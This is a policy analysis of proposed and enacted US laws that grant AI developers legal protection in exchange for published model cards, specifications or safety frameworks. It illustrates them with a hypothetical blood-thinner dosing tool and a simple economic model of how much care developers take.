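# Does conditioning legal protection on transparency documents improve AI safety?

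## What it means to condition legal protection on a document

A safe harbor protects a party from some legal claims if it meets stated conditions. In a disclosure-based safe harbor, the main condition is publishing or handing over a document. American securities law has had one since 1995, which protects companies' forecasts if they come with adequate warnings. Since 2025, legislators have proposed similar protections for AI developers. The U.S. Senate's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (RISE Act) would shield a developer whose tool misleads a doctor, lawyer or other licensed expert. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444) would shield the makers of the largest models after a catastrophe. Other proposals would increase developers' liability. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reported in October 2026 on one of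 them, Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers.

Supporters of the bargain hope that a developer with less to fear in court will reveal more about its product's flaws. The worry is that it will instead publish text written to persuade a judge. This section starts with what an injured person can do without the bargain, which shows what is at stake.

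### How an injured person sues

In a hypothetical case, a hospital physician treating a patient with failing kidneys asks an AI tool for the right dose of a blood thinner. The tool returns the dose for someone with healthy kidneys. The physician prescribes it, and the patient has a brain haemorrhage that leaves them with permanent damage. The developer never tested the tool's dosing advice for people with kidney disease, although its competitors routinely test theirs.

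The patient can sue under tort law, which lets people claim money from those who wrongfully harm them. In the United States this is mostly state law, and judges built most of it case by case. The usual claim is negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), the patient must prove that the developer owed a duty and breached it, that the patient suffered an injury the law recognises, and that the breach caused the injury.

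Duty is easy to establish. As Lawfare notes, a company owes reasonable care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk. The duty does not depend on a contract, so it does not matter that the patient never used the tool. Breach depends on what a reasonable developer would have tested, and the competitors' practice is good evidence of that. Causation is harder to prove. The patient must show that the injury would not have happened without the breach and that the connection is direct enough for the law to count it, which typically means that the developer could reasonably have anticipated the harm. The developer will reply that the physician should have looked up the dose.

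A patient who proves all of this can recover damages for medical costs and for pain and suffering, plus a further sum as punishment if the developer behaved especially badly. The patient can also sue the physician. Doctors must show the care and prudence that prevail in the medical community, which is a stricter standard than ordinary reasonable care.

Strict liability does not depend on how careful the defendant was. Under products liability, its best-known form, someone injured by a defective product can recover from the commercial seller without showing that anyone was careless. The patient would still have to prove that the tool was defective when the developer sold it and that the defect caused the haemorrhage. The law is unsettled on whether products liability applies to the dosing tool at all. Ramakrishnan writes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that negligence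 is the only tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today, and that no state court has clearly resolved whether software is a product or a service.

Recklessness is more serious than negligence. California's standard jury instruction for elder-abuse cases, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 3113. "Recklessness" Explained* (2025), requires that the defendant knew harm was highly probable and knowingly disregarded the risk. The developer that never ran the kidney test probably would not meet that definition, because it did not know harm was highly probable. If its engineers had run the test, found the tool wrong for a third of such patients and warned management, and management had released it anyway, the developer would look reckless under nearly any definition.

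Definitions of recklessness differ, though. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American case law, extends recklessness to a defendant with "reason to know" the alarming facts, which might cover a developer that skipped an obvious test. Courts have not settled on a definition, and Rapp's *The Wreckage of Recklessness* describes two centuries of failure to interpret the concept precisely. Both the RISE Act and SB 3444 withdraw their protection for recklessness, so a court's definition determines whether a developer that never looked for a danger is protected.

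### Requiring, punishing and rewarding disclosure

A legislature that wants information from developers can simply require it. Illinois did so in 2026 with SB 315, which is separate from SB 3444. According to *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, a briefing by the law firm McDermott, the duties in SB 315 closely match those in California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and New York's RAISE Act (unrelated to the federal RISE Act), but SB 315 also requires annual outside audits. State officials enforce it, and private individuals have no right to sue under it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) argues for publication requirements on the ground that the industry remains opaque in key areas. It pairs those requirements with independent checks on what companies publish.

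Required disclosure can help the patient in court. People harmed by an AI system may struggle to prove its role, or even to notice it. *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024), from the US Commerce Department agency NTIA, describes how published information can help them see what caused the harm and decide whether to seek a remedy. If the developer had to publish its test coverage, the patient's lawyer could see that nobody had tested for kidney disease.

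Law can also punish false statements. In 2015 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, alleged deception by sellers of phone apps that supposedly detected melanoma by running an algorithm on photographs of moles. The sellers eventually settled. Such punishment discourages false claims, but it doesn't make a company publish anything, and a cautious lawyer might well advise the dosing tool's developer to say less.

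Rewarding disclosure with protection is meant to overcome that caution. Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, a report from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, calls ordinary liability the stick and immunity the carrot. The argument for immunity starts from a weakness in liability. Ramakrishnan expects the threat of lawsuits to discourage developers from investigating and disclosing new risks, even though society depends heavily on developers to discover them. Protection from lawsuits ought to make developers more willing to disclose those risks.

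Many people accept the premise but reject the conclusion. Ramakrishnan instead favors regulation before harm occurs, with government bodies or credibly neutral experts empowered to check that developers investigate and reduce risks properly. In comments to NTIA, The Future Society, a policy organisation, warned of "liability-washing", in which a company commissions an outside audit to evade liability. A company could publish a document for the same purpose. Also, the developer's account of its tests is evidence the patient can use under a publication requirement, but under a safe harbor it defeats the patient's claim, and the developer knows this when writing it.

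A statute can combine these methods. The RISE Act, for example, still allows claims for fraud and knowing misrepresentation, so a developer that lied about its kidney tests could not use the Act to block a fraud claim.

### Immunity, rebuttable presumption, affirmative defense

How much a developer gains from publishing depends on the form of the protection. Suppose the developer of the dosing tool has published everything a statute requires, including a statement that the tool's advice "may be inaccurate for some patients".

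Immunity defeats a claim entirely unless the developer's conduct reaches a stated level of fault, such as recklessness. A patient can therefore prove duty, breach, injury and causation and still lose to a developer that carelessly failed to run a test. If the developer recklessly ignored a warning from its engineers, immunity no longer applies and the ordinary lawsuit can proceed. But the proof of that warning is in the developer's files. Federal courts expect a complaint to contain enough facts to make the claim plausible, so the patient may need some sign of the warning before the court will order the developer to hand over those files.

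The physician gets no immunity under the RISE Act. The Office of Senator Cynthia Lummis (2025), who sponsored the act, stated in *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* that licensed professionals remain ultimately responsible for their advice. The patient can collect from the physician if a competent doctor would have checked the dose, but has no one to collect from if a competent doctor would have trusted the tool.

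A rebuttable presumption is weaker. The court starts by assuming that a developer with the right documents took reasonable care, but the patient can overturn that assumption with evidence. Here the competitors' routine kidney tests could well be enough for the patient to win. A negligence claimant has to prove carelessness anyway, so the presumption would mainly affect cases where the claimant can show little except that the tool went badly wrong. Ramakrishnan wants courts to let juries infer carelessness from a clear malfunction alone, and a presumption in the developer's favour would weaken that inference.

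Presumptions can also favour the claimant. Haykel suggests presuming the developer liable if a patient traces an injury to a departure from industry best practice. The developer would then have to show that it had complied with the applicable standards or, where none existed, maintained reasonable safeguards.

An affirmative defense is one that the defendant must raise and prove. It gives a reason why the defendant is not liable without denying the accusation, according to FindLaw's legal dictionary. If proved, it defeats or limits the claim even when the claimant has proved every part of it (Pysno, 2011). California's SB 813, a 2025 proposal, would have offered this defense to developers that obtained safety certification from a private body. In the dosing case, a patient who had proved negligence would win unless the developer proved that its documents met the statute's standard, in which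 case the patient would lose, as under immunity.

So the name of the protection does not determine how strong it is. An affirmative defense that requires only proof of publication could protect even the developer that ignored its engineers, which would make it more generous than immunity that excludes recklessness. A defense that requires proof of careful testing would make the developer's conduct an issue at trial again. The categories also overlap, because a court may treat a statutory immunity as something the defendant has to plead and prove. The RISE Act does not specify who carries that burden.

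### The documents

Four types of document recur in these proposals, and they contain quite different things.

A model card is a public document on a model's training data, tests, intended uses, limits and safeguards. Under the RISE Act's definition, the card must also follow industry standards and be at least as rigorous as the cards of the developer's peers. A reader would expect the card to say whether anyone had tested the dosing tool for kidney disease, and with what result.

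A model specification consists of the instructions and guiding documents that set how a model is meant to behave. Under the RISE Act, it includes the system prompt (text the model receives before the user's question, which the user normally cannot see), any "constitution" that guided training, and the instructions given to the people whose ratings shaped the model. For the dosing tool, a specification might show that the developer had told the model to answer with a single number and never to ask about kidney function, instructions that a model card could omit.

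A frontier framework is a developer's published plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. SB 3444 uses the term "safety and security protocol" and calls for a high-level summary of the developer's tests, the thresholds at which a risk becomes critical, the safeguards, any use of outside assessors, cybersecurity, and monitoring after release. The accompanying transparency report identifies a particular model and summarises the assessment results and the developer's response.

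Neither would help the patient with the haemorrhage. SB 3444 concerns "critical harm", which means death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage, caused in specified ways, such as with a biological weapon. An excellent framework may not cover blood thinners at all, and a good model card for a medical tool may not cover the security of the developer's servers.

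### What has to happen for anyone to be safer

Between the legal offer and a patient who avoids a haemorrhage lies a chain of five links:

1. **The offer attracts developers.** Participation is voluntary, and Haykel points out that bad actors, firms short of cash and firms that see too little benefit can stay away. Their products may be the more dangerous ones.
2. **The document contains something specific.** "Wrong dose in 31 of 100 test cases involving kidney disease" is specific. "May be inaccurate for some patients" would fit almost any medical software.
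3. **The legal test rejects empty text.** If the vague sentence earns the same protection as the precise one, the developer has little legal reason to write the precise one.
4. **Someone able to act reads it.** The patient will not. A hospital pharmacist, an insurer or a regulator might.
5. **Conduct changes.** The hospital switches off the dosing feature, or the developer repairs it.

The reader in the fourth link could work for the developer. A company that has to describe its kidney tests may realize while drafting the description that it never ran any, and then run them. But if nobody learns anything from the document or acts on it, the patient receives the same wrong dose and has also lost a legal claim.

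"Safer" here means fewer or smaller harms, so a longer model card or a higher score on a transparency index does not count by itself. The count must include harms the safe harbor causes as well as those it prevents, because tort law deters carelessness as well as compensating for it, and protection removes some of that deterrence. Suppose the tool would injure 100 patients a year under ordinary law. If specific warnings lead hospitals to prevent 30 of those injuries, but the protected developer postpones repairs and 40 more follow, injuries rise to 110 a year even though the documents have improved. Where a state already requires a document, the safe harbor deserves credit only for what it adds.

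## What the AI bills ask for and what they give

The RISE Act and Illinois's SB 3444 are the clearest attempts so far to offer protection from lawsuits in exchange for published documents. Neither has become law. The RISE Act requires fairly detailed documents, and SB 3444 requires much less.

### The RISE Act

Under the U.S. Senate bill, a developer is immune from civil liability for errors its product makes while a learned professional (a licensed expert such as a doctor or lawyer) uses it to serve a client, but only if the developer publishes the documents itself. "Developer" includes companies that train or modify a model and companies that sell one under their own brand. If a startup builds the blood-thinner dosing tool on a large lab's model and sells it, both companies could count as developers. But the startup may not know what data the lab trained on or what the lab told its human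 raters. It would have to get that information from the lab or go without protection.

The professional must also exercise independent judgment when using the tool. An injured patient could therefore argue that a physician who copied the dose without thinking exercised no judgment, so the developer gets no immunity. The text doesn't settle whether a court should look at the physician's general role or at what the physician did that day.

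The bill covers two kinds of error. One is an output that is false, misleading or incomplete in a way that "a reasonable developer could foresee would cause harm". The other is a failure at a task that the product expressly or implicitly advertises. The wrong dose fits both. Since negligence claims tend to depend on foreseeability, the immunity removes the claims that would otherwise be strongest. An error that no developer could have foreseen falls outside the first definition, but a patient would struggle to win a claim over it anyway.

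In return, the developer must publish a model card and a model specification before deployment and keep both current. It must also give professionals clear documentation of the product's known limitations, its failure modes and the fields it suits.

A developer that never tested the dosing tool on kidney patients has no *known* limitation there to document. The model card might reveal the omission, because the developer has to describe its evaluation methods at least as rigorously as its peers do. Read literally, though, that requirement covers only the description, so a developer could meet it by describing minimal testing in great detail. The patient would then have to persuade a court that the testing itself had to be rigorous.

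The specification is harder to water down than a model card because it includes the system prompt word for word, while a lawyer can soften a model card's prose. The developer may redact only trade secrets unrelated to safety, and it must give a written reason for each redaction. The reason only has to explain why the passage is a trade secret. The bill doesn't assign anyone to check these reasons, so the first independent check might come in a lawsuit, when a patient argues that the developer lost its immunity by redacting improperly.

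#### Updates, and claims that survive

A developer has 30 days to update its documents after it deploys a new version or discovers a new and material failure mode. If it misses the deadline, it loses immunity only if the missing update proximately causes a harm after that date. VentureBeat (2025) described a stricter rule, under which the developer loses immunity if it misses the deadline.

Suppose the engineers discover the kidney problem on 1 March. A patient injured on 20 March can't rely on the missing update, because the 30 days haven't passed. A patient injured on 10 April can, but has to show that an update would have prevented the injury. If nobody at the hospital reads model cards, the developer will argue that the missing update didn't cause the injury, and it may well keep its immunity.

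Both patients could also argue that the immunity does not apply, because leaving the tool on sale after the engineers' discovery might count as reckless. The bill still allows fraud claims and state-law claims about use outside professional practice, such as one by a patient who consulted the tool at home. It overrides any other state claim that falls within the immunity.

The RISE Act has no adherence clause, so its protection doesn't depend on the developer following its published document. Suppose the published specification tells the model to ask about kidney function before giving a dose, and the model routinely doesn't. The developer has still published its specification. A court might decide that a developer has not "maintained" a model card that has become false, but the bill doesn't say so explicitly. And the model's failure to follow accurate published instructions doesn't make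 them false.

#### The case for the bill

The Office of Senator Cynthia Lummis argued that current rules expose developers to legal risk even when trained professionals use their tools responsibly, and that differing state standards discourage investment. The published documents would let professionals understand what a tool can and can't do before they rely on it. This argument depends on professionals being able to catch the tool's mistakes. A lawyer can look up whether a case cited by an AI tool exists, and a physician can check a dose. But the physician can't easily find out how often the tool is wrong across thousands of patients and, for that, depends on the developer's tests, so the quality of the model card matters a great deal.

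Daniel Kokotajlo, policy lead at the nonprofit AI Futures Project, wrote that his team had advised Lummis's office during drafting and "tentatively" endorsed the result. VentureBeat lists three reservations:

- **Opting out.** A company can accept liability and keep its specification secret. This follows from the voluntary design, and Kokotajlo's worry is that it would limit transparency in the riskiest situations.
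- **Delay.** Thirty days could be too long in a crisis. The bill requires documents before the first deployment, so this problem arises with later versions and newly discovered failures.
- **Redaction.** Companies might hide too much by calling it intellectual property. Kokotajlo would make them explain how each redaction serves the public interest, which is a more demanding test than whether the passage is a trade secret.

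The bill has not advanced since its introduction on 12 June 2025. AIP's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025* (2025) lists no cosponsors and no later action. In June 2026 another tracker, PolicySoup's *RISE Act of 2025* (2025), still listed it in the Senate Commerce Committee. Its planned effective date, 1 December 2025, has passed.

### Illinois SB 3444

Illinois SB 3444, which State Senator Bill Cunningham filed in February 2026, applies to any developer that has trained a model with more than 10^26 computational operations or at a computing cost above $100 million. The developer would not be liable for a critical harm unless it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. To count as critical, a harm must involve at least 100 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The model must also either cause or materially enable the harm through a chemical, biological, radiological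 or nuclear weapon, or bring it about by acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

Ordinary law still applies below those thresholds. If a model helps someone release a toxin that seriously injures 99 people, the victims can sue the developer for carelessness, but they can't if it injures 100 and the developer has met the document requirements. An Illinois statute can't change other states' laws, so victims elsewhere might still be able to sue under their own.

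#### Following the protocol until release

SB 3444 requires the developer to have published a safety and security protocol and "adhered to that safety and security protocol prior to the release" of the model. The protocol must describe how the developer will monitor for critical harm after release and respond to it, but the adherence requirement doesn't oblige the developer to carry out that part. A developer could promise to watch for customers asking about dangerous pathogens, close the monitoring team a month after release, and keep its immunity unless a court found the closure reckless.

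A developer can also commit to very little in its protocol. The protocol needs only a "high-level summary" of the developer's practices and, for each risk threshold, an "illustrative summary of the potential actions the developer may take". If the protocol says the developer *may* delay a release, the developer can still release on schedule without violating it.

SB 3444 lets developers make "appropriate redactions" to the protocol and each model's report to protect model security, trade secrets and proprietary information. Unlike the RISE Act, it doesn't require written reasons for redactions or prohibit redacting safety information. A developer could plausibly call most of its test results proprietary.

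#### Ways around the documents

A developer can skip the documents for a new model if it doesn't reasonably foresee any material difference in capabilities or risk from a model it has already evaluated in a similar way. The exemption makes sense for minor revisions. But it depends on what the developer foresaw at release, so the developer still doesn't have to produce the documents if an unexpected ability is discovered later, even though unexpected abilities are a large part of what makes these models dangerous.

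A developer that has produced a similar protocol can also qualify through an arrangement with another government. One option is an agreement that gives a federal agency access to the developer's models for research and evaluation and lets the government release information about models already on the market. This could be better than a report written entirely by the developer, because outsiders can test the model. But SB 3444 doesn't require the model to achieve any particular result.

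The other option is a binding commitment to follow the safety and security rules made under Article 56 of the European Union's AI Act. Article 56 provides for codes of practice, which explain how makers of general-purpose models can meet their duties. Under Articles 53 and 55, a company that signs the code can rely on it to demonstrate compliance to European regulators until harmonised standards replace it. Under Illinois's SB 3444, signing would have helped to block a claim by an injured person, which it doesn't do under the AI Act.

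These arrangements count as compliance with the whole subsection that grants the immunity, including its adherence clause. That subsection also contains the exclusion for recklessness, so a defendant might argue that signing the European code satisfies that part too. A court would probably reject this reading.

A separate provision of SB 3444 treats a developer as compliant if it complies with another state's substantially similar safety framework. California already requires large developers to publish a safety framework. If an Illinois court considered the two states' requirements similar enough, a developer could gain immunity from victims' claims in Illinois without disclosing anything beyond what California already requires.

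#### OpenAI, Anthropic and the law professors

OpenAI testified in favour of the bill. In April 2026 its spokesperson Jamie Radice said the company supported such approaches because they reduced the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology. Quartz (2026) reported that another OpenAI representative, Caitlin Niedermeyer, criticised a "patchwork of inconsistent state requirements" and called for a federal framework. Inconsistent state requirements are a reason to prefer uniform rules, but not a reason to include immunity in them.

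Anthropic opposed the bill, although it could have qualified for the protection too. Cesar Fernandez, the company's head of state and local government relations, called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability" (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*). This exaggerates the immunity, which doesn't cover recklessness or smaller harms. Anthropic instead supported SB 3261, which would have required public safety plans and made developers liable for certain harms to children.

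Two law professors also criticised SB 3444 in Munis's article. Anat Lior of Drexel University said that liability for highly dangerous activities typically doesn't depend on the defendant's state of mind. Courts have not settled whether building an advanced model is such an activity, so Lior may be comparing the bill with a stricter rule than the one that now applies. But SB 3444 would set a lower standard than even ordinary negligence. Gabriel Weil of Touro University, who has worked with legislators on bills to increase developers' liability, called the bill's approach "pretty indefensible" because developers would get near-total protection from liability for extreme events in exchange for meeting a very weak requirement. The bill's text largely supports his view that the requirement is weak.

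In May, OpenAI distanced itself from the immunity. "We do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444," Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate in written testimony that Miller (2026), in *It's just a bill*, quotes from the publication *Transformer*. Niedermeyer said OpenAI had supported the bill as a step toward harmonised safety rules and had been silent on the safe harbor, which some people took as an endorsement. But the safe harbor is hard to separate from the rest of the bill. Publication is only a condition of immunity, and SB 3444 sets no penalty for a developer that publishes nothing, so the bill would require almost nothing without the safe harbor.

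OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed SB 315, the successor to SB 3261. SB 3444 stalled. The Senate sent it back to the Assignments Committee on 22 May, the last action on record (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026).

### Protection for passing an outside check

California and Ohio legislators proposed bills that tied a developer's legal protection to approval by a private, outside verifier.

The March 2025 version of California's SB 813 offered both the developer of a certified product and companies that used it an affirmative defense covering everything short of intentional misconduct. The state attorney general would have designated the private certifiers. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), which collects the bill's versions and committee analyses, includes a hypothetical from Senate Judiciary Committee staff in which a company notices serious safety problems with a certified driving system,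 puts it on public streets anyway, and a pedestrian dies. The family could sue neither the company nor the developer. The staff also noted that Fathom, the organisation sponsoring the bill, hoped to become a certifier.

The committee's amendments replaced the defense with a presumption that the developer of a certified product had taken reasonable care. A claimant could rebut the presumption with admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it. Consumer Attorneys of California, an association of lawyers who represent injured people, had argued that courts didn't need a special rule for certified products. It said that a developer could already cite compliance with good standards as evidence of care, and that a bad standard shouldn't defeat a victim's claim.

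The enacted law is close to that position. The text chaptered on 9 September 2026 contains no presumption. An audit under a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm, so a developer can show the audit to the jury and the patient can challenge it. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, describes a voluntary framework that takes effect on 1 January. The state has until January 2028 to develop criteria for its verifiers, so it will take some time to learn whether developers volunteer without a stronger legal reward. The industry group TechNet complained in January 2026 that the bill lacked "clear incentives".

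Ohio's HB 628, introduced in December 2025, also uses the word "presumption", but its presumption is far stronger. It applies if a licensed verifier had approved the product for the risk that caused the injury (Maisva, 2026, *H.B. 628 Bill Analysis*). To overturn it, the claimant needs clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than civil claims normally require. The evidence must show both that the defendant committed one of several listed kinds of misconduct and that this misconduct proximately caused the injury.

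The listed misconduct does not include ordinary carelessness. If a verifier had approved the dosing tool for medication errors, a patient could prove that a reasonable developer would have run the kidney test and still lose. The presumption therefore works much like immunity. But HB 628 does more than the RISE Act to make a developer keep its commitments. Its list includes breaking promises made to the verifier, hiding newly identified risks from it, and failing to make the repairs it prescribes.

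| | RISE Act | Illinois SB 3444 | California SB 813, May 2025 version | Ohio HB 628 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Harm covered** | Errors in a professional's work for a client | Catastrophes above set thresholds | Personal injury and property damage | Injury or damage from a risk the verifier checked |
| **Condition** | Publish a model card and specification; give professionals documentation | Publish a protocol and a report on the model, or use an exemption | Hold a private certificate when the injury happens | Hold a licensed verifier's approval when the injury happens |
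| **Protection** | Immunity | Immunity | Presumption of reasonable care | Presumption against liability |
| **Must the developer follow its document or promises?** | No | Until release | Certifier must decertify products that fall short of its requirements | Breaking promises to the verifier can defeat the presumption |
| **How a claimant gets past it** | Recklessness, willful misconduct, or a missed update that caused the harm | Intent or recklessness, or an unmet condition | Contrary evidence | Clear and convincing evidence of listed misconduct that caused the injury |
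| **Outcome** | In committee | Stalled | Enacted without the presumption | Introduced in December 2025 |

Whether outside checks work well enough to justify legal protection depends on who pays the verifier and what the verifier is allowed to see.

### Narrower defenses already in force

Utah has enacted a small version of the bargain for mental-health chatbots. The summary in the Utah Legislature's *H.B. 452* (2025) refers to "rebuttable presumptions", but Epstein Becker Green's *Utah Law Aims to Regulate AI Mental Health Chatbots* describes the operative provision as an affirmative defense. To use the defense, a supplier must prove that it created a written policy, implemented it, filed it with the state's Division of Consumer Protection, and was complying with it at the time of the alleged violation. The supplier must also have kept documentation of the chatbot's development.

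The policy must describe, among other things, how licensed mental-health professionals took part in developing the chatbot and how the supplier regularly tests it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Chatbots in Check*. The company must be following the policy at the time of the violation, so one that files an excellent policy and later abandons it loses the defense. SB 3444 would have protected a developer that abandoned its policy after release, unless a court found the developer reckless. But Utah's defense requires companies to file the policy with an agency, so a user's family may never see it.

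Under the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, a company can avoid liability for a violation that it discovers through adversarial testing. It can also avoid liability for a violation that it discovers through an internal review, if it substantially follows the AI risk-management framework of NIST, the US standards agency, or another recognised framework. The Act requires no public document in exchange for this defense. Only the state attorney general can enforce the Act, so the defense does not protect a company from an injured patient's negligence claim.

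### Publication without immunity

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 require the largest developers to produce documents much like those in SB 3444. None of the three gives developers general immunity from injury claims in return. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a common template in which a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework covering matters such as risk thresholds, review before deployment, cybersecurity and incident response. The developer must also publish a report before deploying a new or modified frontier model. Illinois's framework and audit requirements begin in January 2028.

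Illinois's SB 315 goes further than SB 3444. It requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, or within 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework, with a good-faith exception. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law's safe harbor only lets a developer comply through an equivalent federal standard instead of the state's, and that standard must require audits at least as rigorous as those in Illinois.

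These laws weaken the case for SB 3444, since legislators have obtained the same kind of document without giving up victims' claims. They weaken the case for the RISE Act less, because they concern catastrophic risk and very large models and may not require the maker of a dosing tool to publish anything. Legal summaries of these laws also list report contents such as intended uses and risk assessments, but not the system prompt or the instructions to human raters. The RISE Act could therefore still produce information that nobody currently has to publish.

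### Federal drafts that offer relief from state law

Recent federal proposals offer developers a different benefit, freedom from state AI regulation. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026), large developers would have to publish frameworks and, starting within a year of enactment, hire a licensed outside verifier every six months. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day. For three years, states could not enforce laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, a restriction that would probably affect SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 most.

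The injured patient would keep the negligence claim. eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance* (2026) reports that the draft leaves generally applicable state laws and common-law remedies in place. Critics mostly object to the loss of state regulation. Bullock (*Congress Should Do Something*, 2026) calls the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thinks that as written it would do more harm than good because it overrides so much state law.

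In July, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan released a *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the FRONTIER Act. According to the summary, large developers would have to write, publish, implement and comply with a framework. This full adherence clause would still apply after a developer releases a model. Developers would also face annual audits, and the Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development or use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

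In exchange, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers in the areas it covers, which are transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification, and incident reporting. It would preserve generally applicable laws, which should include negligence. A developer might still argue that a verdict against it over a poor safety audit amounts to a state obligation about auditing, since American courts have sometimes treated tort duties as state requirements under other federal statutes. That argument is harder to win because the Act expressly exempts general laws, and it seems very unlikely to affect a claim about a wrong dose.

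Senate negotiators were working on their own bill by September. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that they wanted it to impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. How much the duty of care would help the patient depends on whether the final text lets private individuals enforce it.

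## What the protection does to a developer's incentives

Immunity weakens a developer's financial reason to prevent harm, so offering it in exchange for a published document improves safety only if the document prevents more harm than the weaker incentive allows. Economists' standard model of liability gives a rough idea of how much harm the document would have to prevent.

### How much care a developer takes

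Suppose thousands of hospitals use the blood-thinner dosing tool, so that a serious flaw in it would do $1 billion of harm. The developer can lower the risk by spending money on care, for example by testing the tool on kidney cases and fixing what it finds. The model has four quantities:

- *x* is the developer's spending on care.
- *p(x)* is the probability that the harm occurs, which falls as *x* rises.
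- *H* is the size of the harm.
- *s* is the share of the harm that the developer expects to pay for. It is usually well below 1, because some victims never learn that the tool was at fault, others can't prove it, and a bankrupt company can't pay everyone.

The developer chooses the *x* that minimises *x + s·p(x)·H*. Society bears the whole harm, so the best choice for society minimises *x + p(x)·H*. A developer that pays for only part of the harm therefore spends too little on care.

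These invented numbers illustrate how the parts interact. Let *H* = 1,000, *s* = 0.2 and *p(x)* = 0.1·e^(−x/5), with dollar amounts in millions. A developer that spends nothing on care has a 10% chance of causing the harm, and each $3.5 million it spends halves that chance.

When the developer has spent *x* million dollars on care, one more dollar reduces its expected payments by 4·e^(−x/5) dollars. This exceeds one dollar until *x* reaches 5·ln 4, or $6.9 million, so the developer stops there, with a 2.5% chance of harm. Society gains five times as much from each dollar of care, so the social optimum is 5·ln 20, or $15.0 million, where the chance of harm is 0.5%.

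With immunity, the developer pays only *d*, the cost of the document, and *r*, the cost of the least care that avoids recklessness. It accepts immunity if *r + d* is less than the $11.9 million that ordinary liability costs it ($6.9 million in care plus $5.0 million in expected payments). If *r* is $2 million and *d* is $1 million, immunity costs $3 million, so the developer accepts. Its spending on care then falls from $6.9 million to $2 million, and the chance of harm rises to 6.7%.

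Expected harm rises from $25 million to $67 million. People who read the document would have to cut harm by about 63% to bring it back to $25 million. If the developer's savings also count as a benefit, the break-even cut is 57%. Readers might achieve this if kidney patients suffered most of the harm and hospitals stopped using the tool for them. A warning that the tool "may be inaccurate for some patients" would not enable readers to reduce harm that much.

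One objection is that the model treats *s* as fixed, while negligence law excuses a developer that took reasonable care. But if courts set the standard at the ideal $15 million, the developer would still fall short, because complying would cost it $15 million and falling short would cost it $11.9 million. It would comply only if it expected to pay for more than about 37% of the harm its carelessness caused.

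### Weak lawsuits, reputation and presumptions

The result depends heavily on how well lawsuits already work, and they may work badly. Haykel notes that makers of autonomous vehicles escaped all liability in most cases, and that a US jury first held one liable for an Autopilot-related crash in August 2025.

If *s* is 0.05 or less, the developer in the example spends nothing on care, because care would cost more than it saves. Immunity can't reduce that spending any further, and it could raise it to $2 million, because the developer has to avoid recklessness to stay protected. But if *s* is below 0.03, the developer expects to pay less than $3 million without immunity, so it declines the offer. And if courts already punish recklessness severely, the developer would spend the $2 million even without immunity. So where lawsuits are weak, immunity does the public little harm, but developers also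 have little reason to publish anything to get it.

Reputation has a similar effect to liability. Suppose the harm would also cost the developer $200 million in lost customers. It would then spend $10.4 million on care under liability and $6.9 million under immunity, and readers would have to halve the harm to make up for the reduced care. If the developer stood to lose $500 million in customers, readers would have to cut the harm by only 29%. These figures assume that customers learn who caused the harm. They learn this partly from lawsuits, so immunity may also weaken the effect of reputation.

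A rebuttable presumption lowers *s*, but not to zero. If it halved *s*, spending on care would fall to $3.5 million and readers would again have to halve the harm. The developer would want even a fairly weak presumption, because the document pays for itself once *s* falls from 0.20 to about 0.16. At that point readers would need to cut harm by only 18%.

| | Care without the bargain ($ millions) | Care with it ($ millions) | Chance of harm without it | Chance of harm with it | Cut needed from readers |
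|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immunity, *s* = 0.2 | 6.9 | 2.0 | 2.5% | 6.7% | 63% |
| Immunity, *s* = 0.05 | 0 | 2.0 | 10% | 6.7% | None |
| Immunity, with $200 million in lost customers | 10.4 | 6.9 | 1.3% | 2.5% | 50% |
| Presumption that halves *s* | 6.9 | 3.5 | 2.5% | 5.0% | 50% |

### Arguments for the bargain

Weak deterrence from lawsuits is a reason to strengthen liability, though supporters can also reasonably say that giving up such lawsuits would sacrifice little deterrence. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a proposal for model legislation, argues that victims can't prove negligence when only a few labs have access to the evidence. It would therefore make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm. In the model, strict liability pushes *s* towards 1 and care towards $15 million.

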